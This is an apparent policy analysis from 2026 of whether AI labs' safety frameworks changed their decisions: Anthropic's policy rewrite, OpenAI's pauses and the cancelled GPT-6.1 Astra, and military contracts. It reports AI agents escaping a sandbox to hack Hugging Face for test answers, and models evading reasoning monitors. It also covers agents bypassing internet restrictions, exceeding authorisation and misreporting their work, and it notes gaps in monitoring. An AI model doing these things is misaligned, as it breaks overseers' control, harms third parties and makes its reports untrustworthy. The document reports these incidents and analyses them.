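### Was it a broken promise?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time in February 2026 that stopping its training would not have helped anyone, and that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. Anthropic gave a similar reason in the policy, arguing that if careful developers stopped and careless ones didn't, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

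Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, put more weight on flaws in the old design. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were less capable, or safeguards better, than they might be. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments, but he expected the pressure to grow.

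He also thought some of the old requirements were impossible to meet in time. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect its models from state-backed attackers by then without something like a pause, which might last years. A pause might also fail as a warning, because a lab can lose confidence that a model is safe long before it can persuade anyone that the model is dangerous. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk that prompted it was high.

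But Karnofsky thought the old policy had partly succeeded. He believed Anthropic had made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than it would have without something like the policy. The work needed many teams that had other priorities, and having a public goal helped to get their cooperation. He was unsure whether the goal had been worth so much effort. Although he is an insider, his account is still good evidence that the policy constrained Anthropic, and it suggests that a promise can change what a lab does before the lab withdraws it.

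Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. One recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and others said people had made career decisions because of it. Some also pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stood to make fortunes from the company's growth. The main reply was that the policy had always been open to revision and contained an exit clause. Karnofsky nevertheless accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment.

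The texts support part of each case. Anthropic had always described the policy as a living document, and it changed the policy openly and published the new version, so formally it withdrew the promise without breaking it. The exit clause is a much weaker defence, because Anthropic never invoked it. To do so, Anthropic would have had to point to a competitor passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and take its case to the government. Instead, it wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen".

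Karnofsky argued that waiting to use the clause would have sent other labs a worse message, that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. GovAI also preferred an honest revision to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. But it worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their policies without adopting the new reports. It suggested firmer promises Anthropic could have made on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

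The critics are probably right about what the public had reason to expect, since few readers would take "not to train or deploy" to mean "unless we later decide that this is a bad idea". Anthropic may also be right that keeping the promise would have done little good, but the promise could still have misled the people who relied on it.

### The research threshold in practice

Anthropic's rewritten policy faced its first serious test within nine months. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that the pace of its progress had less than doubled. It gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to a private version of the report and other internal data.

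In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

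METR also published a broader study of Anthropic's research, which estimated that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, plausibly between 1.5 and 2.8 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other labs go faster.

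On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Karnofsky says the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down after crossing a threshold like this, unless its safeguards were good enough. Under the new one, Anthropic could continue with the planned logging, research and reports. The February rewrite therefore very probably changed what Anthropic had to do, although the definition of the threshold also changed and Anthropic might have tried to use the old policy's exit clause.

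The episode also gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about honesty. Anthropic declared a threshold crossed based on a forecast, and it would have been far more reluctant to do so if the declaration had required it to stop. But companies can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so securities law may have done as much as the new policy to prompt the disclosure.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

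OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its own requirements in the relevant area if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

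This resembles Anthropic's policy between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI starts with strict requirements and can relax them if a rival is careless. Anthropic now starts with weaker promises and will strengthen them if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. OpenAI's approach is better for safety when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the strict requirements then stay in force.

The clause could still allow a large reduction in safeguards. OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet once a dangerous system is publicly available, because a second one may add little risk. The requirement to be more protective than the rival also helps little if the rival has almost no safeguards. The public announcement may be the most useful condition, because it gives regulators and customers a chance to object.

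### From separate promises to joint ones

During 2026 the labs talked increasingly about slowing down together. In June Anthropic published a report on AI that builds AI. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company said it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

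Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab and check whether it followed its stated practices. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with China, while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips.

The evaluators would do the checking that a conditional promise needs. But Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement.

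Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all expressed support for a slowdown. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Some readers suspected that Anthropic was marketing itself before its stock market listing. The leading labs would also lose less than the labs behind them from an agreement that preserved everyone's position.

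Meanwhile, Anthropic kept accelerating its AI development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that Amodei made his appeal while METR was studying the company's faster progress. A lab can want everyone to slow down and still think it pointless to slow down alone, so this isn't necessarily hypocritical. But the labs had to give up little to support a joint slowdown until they had agreed on one.

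Anthropic's prospectus also shows how hard it would be to control the pace of progress. The company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in early November it added that this had already happened. Much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators", such as the test scores of finished models. A limit on progress that relied on such evidence could take effect too late.

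*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed putting the limits into law. Its outline includes outside audits, embedded evaluators, controls on the overall pace of frontier AI, and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law with large enough penalties would directly change the labs' incentives, so they wouldn't need to trust each other. Amodei still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

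Any limit on capability, whether set by law or by agreement between labs, needs a measure that labs can't easily get around. Perplexity would be a poor choice on its own, because it measures only how well a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at planning or hacking without improving its predictions, so a lab could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became considerably more dangerous.

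## Have safety rules stopped or delayed an AI model?

Labs have delayed or restricted several models because of safety concerns, and in September 2026 OpenAI dropped one planned release. It is harder to show that a written rule caused these decisions. In the table, each case has a grade for its effect, from 1 (a decision reversed) to 4 (a decision only described in the charter's language), and a separate rating for how well the public evidence links it to a rule.

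| Case | Grade | Link to a written rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | 2: full release delayed by nine months | Weak, because the Charter predicted such restrictions but did not require them |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | 3: stronger safeguards | Strong |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | 3: access for selected organisations only | None, because Anthropic's policy did not require it |
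| First training pause (OpenAI, July–August 2026) | 2: training delayed | Weak, because OpenAI was mainly responding to a security breach |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, August–September 2026) | 2: development delayed; 3: safeguards added at release | Strong |
| Second training pause (OpenAI, September 2026) | 2: training delayed | Moderate, because OpenAI cited a failed assumption in its own safety case |
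| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | 1 for this version; 2 for the product line | Plausible, but OpenAI is not known to have cited a rule |

The table leaves out the two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally requested, because OpenAI has not said which models they affected.

### GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019 but published only a small version. It worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. In the announcement, it quoted its Charter, in which it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

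OpenAI normally published its models, but it held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019. The delay did OpenAI little harm, because it had no product to sell at the time. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and the delay did attract attention. The benefit to the public may not have lasted the full nine months, since two recent graduates built their own copy in August for about $50,000 of computing.

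Claude Opus 4 is a clearer case of a safety rule affecting a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the policy's threshold, so it released Opus 4 in May 2025 with the safeguards in place as a precaution.

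This took Anthropic staff time and extra computing and led to refusals of some legitimate questions, but it isn't known to have postponed the launch. A company worried about its reputation might have added filters for biological weapons anyway, but Karnofsky's account of how the policy got other teams to cooperate suggests that Anthropic would have done less without the policy.

### Claude Mythos Preview

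In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The research group Epoch AI later examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws.

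No written rule required the restriction. Anthropic's safety framework had no capability threshold for hacking, and the company acknowledged in the system card (the safety report published with the model) that the framework was not why it limited access. The case shows that a lab can give up sales over a danger its framework doesn't cover, but it isn't evidence that the framework constrained the lab.

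Apart from safety, limited computing power is probably the best explanation for the restricted release. Mythos Preview was expensive to run, and Anthropic might have struggled to serve everyone who wanted it. Restricting access also made the model famous. Anthropic promised the selected organisations up to $100 million in free use, which weakens the computing-power explanation, although public demand would have used far more.

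On 9 June Anthropic made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The two months in between gave Anthropic time both to build those safeguards and to find more computing power, so the release does not show whether safety concerns caused the delay.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's year is much better documented, because the company published dated accounts of what it found and what it paused. In July 2026 it was testing how well several models could hack, and had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that the tests would show the models' full ability. AI agents escaped the closed testing environment, shared their discoveries with one another, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. According to OpenAI's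 *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, and it admitted responsibility on 21 July.

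By then OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the tests. Its staff had noticed the agents' messages in May, and responders had let a suspicious test continue in June. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an internal team had seen models reach the open internet in late May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related incident in early July did not know about the agents' message board or understand how much the messages mattered. It has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

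This was partly a failure of communication, but OpenAI's rules also had a gap. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against severe harm before the company deploys a model rated High. It requires such safeguards during development only at the next level, Critical, where they apply whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High, and describes the research model as comparable in scale. A research model could therefore go through dangerous tests without many of the safeguards that a product would have.

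OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its most advanced training runs. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

Training had probably made the agents more likely to cheat. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found one training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, and were sometimes rewarded for it. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI might have prevented some of the damage by giving the agents an acceptable way to abandon a task, which would not have required any rule about dangerous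 capabilities.

### The first pause

After tracing the attack to its own agents, OpenAI halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each type of work before restarting it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, more than five weeks after the discovery.

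OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a sum. It estimated that monitoring a model now takes extra computing equal to roughly 20% of what the model uses, although the figure varies widely between kinds of work.

The Preparedness Framework probably didn't trigger the delay. Almost any company would take its systems offline after discovering a break-in, and OpenAI also had to worry about legal claims and further attacks on other people's computers. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) was still saying it would review the incident under the framework once its investigation was complete. The framework had more influence on what happened to Astra.

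### How Astra reached the Critical level

Astra, OpenAI's next planned release, had no part in the attack. But on 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

A model reaches this level under the framework if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

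OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier lab committed to slowing one of its models because of hacking risks. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold on 18 August while engineers moved them to more secure systems.

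OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. It had also scored 100% on a public benchmark of attacks using known flaws. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of that material before, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

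OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. It had trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with hacking and added monitors that could stop a user's task if the model seemed to be doing something unauthorised. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI warned other customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security.

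Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on some safety tests before release. In one set of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did.

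Other results were worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI still concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI may have been right, but the monitoring it had strengthened was less dependable for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

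### Did the framework cause the delay?

OpenAI treated Astra more strictly than its other models, which is the best evidence that the framework caused part of the delay. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI required its new monitoring for training and evaluations involving tools, for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It also gave work with Astra its strictest security controls, which it applied to other hacking-related work too. The incident alone would not explain the extra monitoring, since Astra had nothing to do with it, but the possible Critical rating does.

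It is less clear how much the framework delayed the release. Axios reported in August that the timing of the launch was unclear, so there was no public date to measure a delay against. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing the possible Critical rating, but it would have spent some of that time on ordinary launch preparation. Axios also quoted a White House official who described OpenAI's plans as a decision "to delay the release", which suggests that OpenAI had intended to release it sooner.

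The announcements may have been partly publicity, since calling a model dangerously good at hacking also advertises how capable it is. At the launch, OpenAI said Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the phased release to Anthropic's handling of Mythos. But OpenAI also halted training jobs and spent heavily on monitoring, which publicity doesn't require.

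#### Rules written after the model

The more serious criticism is that OpenAI did not decide what the Critical level required until a model was about to reach it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, had pointed out that the company specified responses for the High level but not for Critical. Sixteen months later, OpenAI still had to work out the Critical responses, with a model already finished or nearly finished.

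Under the framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development at the Critical level until adequate safeguards existed. On 7 August it listed new controls, paused the Astra work that did not meet them and let the rest continue. It gave Astra the Critical rating only in September, when it considered the safeguards for release adequate.

OpenAI could say that it followed its own rule, because in August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and by the time it was sure, it had the safeguards. A stricter reader could answer that a lab most needs to halt while it is still finding out how dangerous a model is. Waiting for certainty also creates an awkward incentive, because the lab can avoid halting by finishing the safeguards before the assessment.

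OpenAI wrote the new requirements, decided whether Astra met them and stood to profit if it did. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders make the final decision. This arrangement doesn't mean they decided badly. Outside groups tested Astra, but the framework gave none of them the power to block its release.

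OpenAI has a reasonable defence for not writing detailed safeguards in April 2025. No model was then close to Astra's ability, and a list of controls might have missed how the Hugging Face agents worked together. But some of the controls OpenAI added in August, such as closer monitoring of tests and better isolation from the internet, were hardly new. It could have required them earlier for any model learning to hack, and they might have stopped the July attack.

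The framework therefore probably made OpenAI stop and examine Astra, while OpenAI learned much of what to look for from the attack a few weeks earlier. Without the attack, OpenAI might have chosen weaker safeguards and still declared that they met the Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and OpenAI said that the new version would cover training as well as deployment.

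The release also led to the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had broken California law, although that complaint concerned the company's other framework.

### The second pause

On 20 September, less than three weeks after the release, an agent in another training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. It was trying to identify the author of a blog post, so the immediate harm was small. But OpenAI had said that agents in this environment could not reach the live internet, and its safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run) relied on that claim.

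The safety case also assumed that monitoring would catch any successful attempt, and this assumption proved more accurate. Mint reports that the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, whereas the agents' activity in the spring and summer had gone on for weeks. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

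OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It promised not to restart until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its systems again. It also abandoned further training of the model involved. This stop condition was better than the one it applied to Astra in August, because OpenAI specified both what would stop and what had to happen before work resumed.

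Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days, but that seems to count from the first run OpenAI stopped. The wider pause began later, so it must have been somewhat shorter. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research systems. The agents found more ways to escape, which the company said it had fixed.

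OpenAI lost time and one model to the pause. A desire to avoid another embarrassing incident would explain the pause nearly as well as safety concerns would, particularly since the whole industry was debating a slowdown that month. Outsiders also can't be sure that OpenAI met its own condition for restarting. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

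These accounts also depend on what OpenAI chooses to disclose, and when. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes a related incident that the company did not disclose while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack. There could be other incidents that should have led to a pause but did not.

### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's training was still paused on 28 September, when the company announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model was worse than its predecessor at reporting its own work honestly and at staying within what users had authorised.

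The model had improved in other ways. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In Mint's account, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. OpenAI had just studied the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents showed how dangerous persistence could be, so it had good reason to be wary of a more persistent model that was also more willing to act without permission.

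Jain did not cite the Preparedness Framework in the published reports, but a connection is plausible. The framework requires safeguards against a model with dangerous hacking abilities acting on its own, as well as against customers misusing it. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so it would very likely have given GPT-6.1 Astra the same rating. If GPT-6.1 Astra was more likely to exceed its authority, the framework gave OpenAI a reason to hold it back.

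The other explanations are also strong. Florida had asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Releasing a model with these known problems would have been legally reckless. The model might also have been a poor product, since customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done.

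The pause itself may have contributed to the decision to give up the launch. OpenAI could hardly retrain GPT-6.1 Astra while keeping its most capable models out of training, so it had little chance of fixing the faults for an early October launch. It could still have released the model as it was or waited until later that month, but it cancelled the launch on the same day that Anthropic released a competing model. That visible loss makes this the best public example of a lab reversing a release over safety.

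### What happened to the Astra line

The cancellation didn't end the Astra line. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable. The company also sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model from the same generation. On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI never publicly released a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, so reports that it was cancelled were correct. For customers waiting for a better Astra, the effect was closer to a delay, since they got one about two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to launch. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised lower prices than for GPT-6 Astra and better results on professional work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI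 was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so investors do not seem to have punished it severely for the cancellation.

GPT-6.2 Astra was rated Critical for cybersecurity, and it was the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI added monitoring and tightened access to the versions that refuse fewer hacking requests. The system card reports that in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

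Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This seems very similar to one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra may still be a clear improvement on the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have fixed the more serious problem, since claiming to have done work that never happened is worse than failing to mention an obstacle. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have published comparable test results for GPT-6.1 Astra. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard its predecessor failed to meet or whether OpenAI lowered that standard.

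## What happens when principles conflict with military contracts?

OpenAI could decide on its own whether GPT-6.2 Astra was ready for release, but a lab with a military contract also has to deal with a powerful customer that may reject its conditions. By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for any lawful purpose. The three companies' responses are especially useful to compare because their written rules on military work differed.

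A lab can set limits on military use in a public principle, a usage policy or a contract term. A public principle covers what the lab itself will not do, and the lab can change it alone. A usage policy covers what customers may not do with the lab's product. The lab normally writes this policy and can revise it, though customers have to accept it. A contract term is the hardest of the three to change, because the lab and the customer negotiate it and both must agree to any revision.

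### Google's pledge and its removal

Google's rules on military work began with a staff revolt. Google was a contractor on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage as part of its process for choosing targets. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, which Palantir later took over.

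Days later, Google published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons designed to hurt people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google also said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and because it lacked some of the required certifications.

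Google signed other contracts while the pledge stood. In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Neither contract clearly broke the pledge, which covered technology whose main purpose was to injure people. Cloud computing has many purposes, even if one customer uses it to pick targets. The same is true of the general-purpose AI models that Google would later sell, so the pledge was already poorly suited to them.

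Google removed its promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance on 4 February 2025, two weeks after President Trump took office. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes a blog post in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave their reasons. They described a global competition for AI leadership in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They also argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

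Hassabis later told Time that the principles had not changed, because the test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. The 2018 list contained that test, but it also banned weapons regardless of the benefits, so removing the ban was a real change. Like the promises to pause, the ban had become harder to keep as the technology improved.

### The classified agreement and the drone contest

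On 28 April 2026 Google confirmed that the Pentagon could use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agreed that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons unless people have "appropriate" oversight and control of them. But they did not define "appropriate", and the government can ask Google to adjust its safety settings and filters.

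Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that legal experts saw no enforceable obligation in the "should not" wording. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, read the terms as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. If he is right, a limit built into Gemini gives no more protection than the wording does.

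Google had meanwhile withdrawn from a different military project, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for directing swarms of autonomous drones by voice. It notified the government on 11 February 2026, after advancing in the competition. It cited a lack of "resourcing", but records seen by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

If the review caused the withdrawal, it influenced this decision more than many published principles have influenced any decision. Google had dropped its public ban on weapons a year earlier. The review apparently distinguished between building something specifically for drone swarms and selling access to a general model. That distinction makes sense as a rule about what Google builds, but it does much less to control how the general model is used, since the Pentagon could use Gemini to plan the same kinds of operation.

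### Why protest worked in 2018 but not in 2026

The Maven petitioners asked Google to cancel one contract and to promise never to build technology for war. Google gave up the contract and made part of the promise. In April 2026, more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They argued that this was the only way to guarantee that Google's models would not contribute to the harms they feared. A day later, Google confirmed an agreement to do classified work.

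The petitioners made up nearly 5% of the roughly 85,000 employees at Alphabet, Google's parent, in 2018, but the roughly 1,000 people who eventually signed the second letter were only about 0.5% of its 2026 workforce of about 190,000. A former engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Google also dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins over the Israeli contract. A third of those who signed the 2026 letter asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation.

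Timing also mattered, because Maven was a known project with a renewal date, which gave staff months to campaign. Google never clearly told employees that it was negotiating the classified agreement, and a DeepMind researcher said many colleagues still didn't know about it afterwards.

The biggest difference was probably how much Google stood to lose by refusing. The Maven contract was worth only a few million dollars at first, although leaked emails showed that managers hoped it would grow far larger. By April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and Google had seen how the government treated Anthropic for refusing them. Google had to weigh the risk of staff leaving against the government's ability to threaten much of its business.

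The 2018 protest still had some effect. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven and might withdraw again. Their reluctance may have delayed the agreement, but it also gave Google a reason to show that its staff no longer had a say.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was already working for the military when its dispute began. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance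 of Americans. The companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had to accept the policy, so it worked much like a contract term.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

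Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

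Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Anthropic's refusal is some of the best evidence that a lab's stated limits can constrain it. The company knew what it stood to lose, and later estimated that full enforcement could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It also tied the refusal to its mission, writing that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

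The refusal may also have helped Anthropic with customers and recruits, and its valuation rose while a court order protected the company. But in February, Anthropic could not have known that a court would protect it. The written policy was not enough by itself, because Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions in the same negotiations. The two limits survived because the company's leaders were willing to lose the customer over them.

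### What the courts decided

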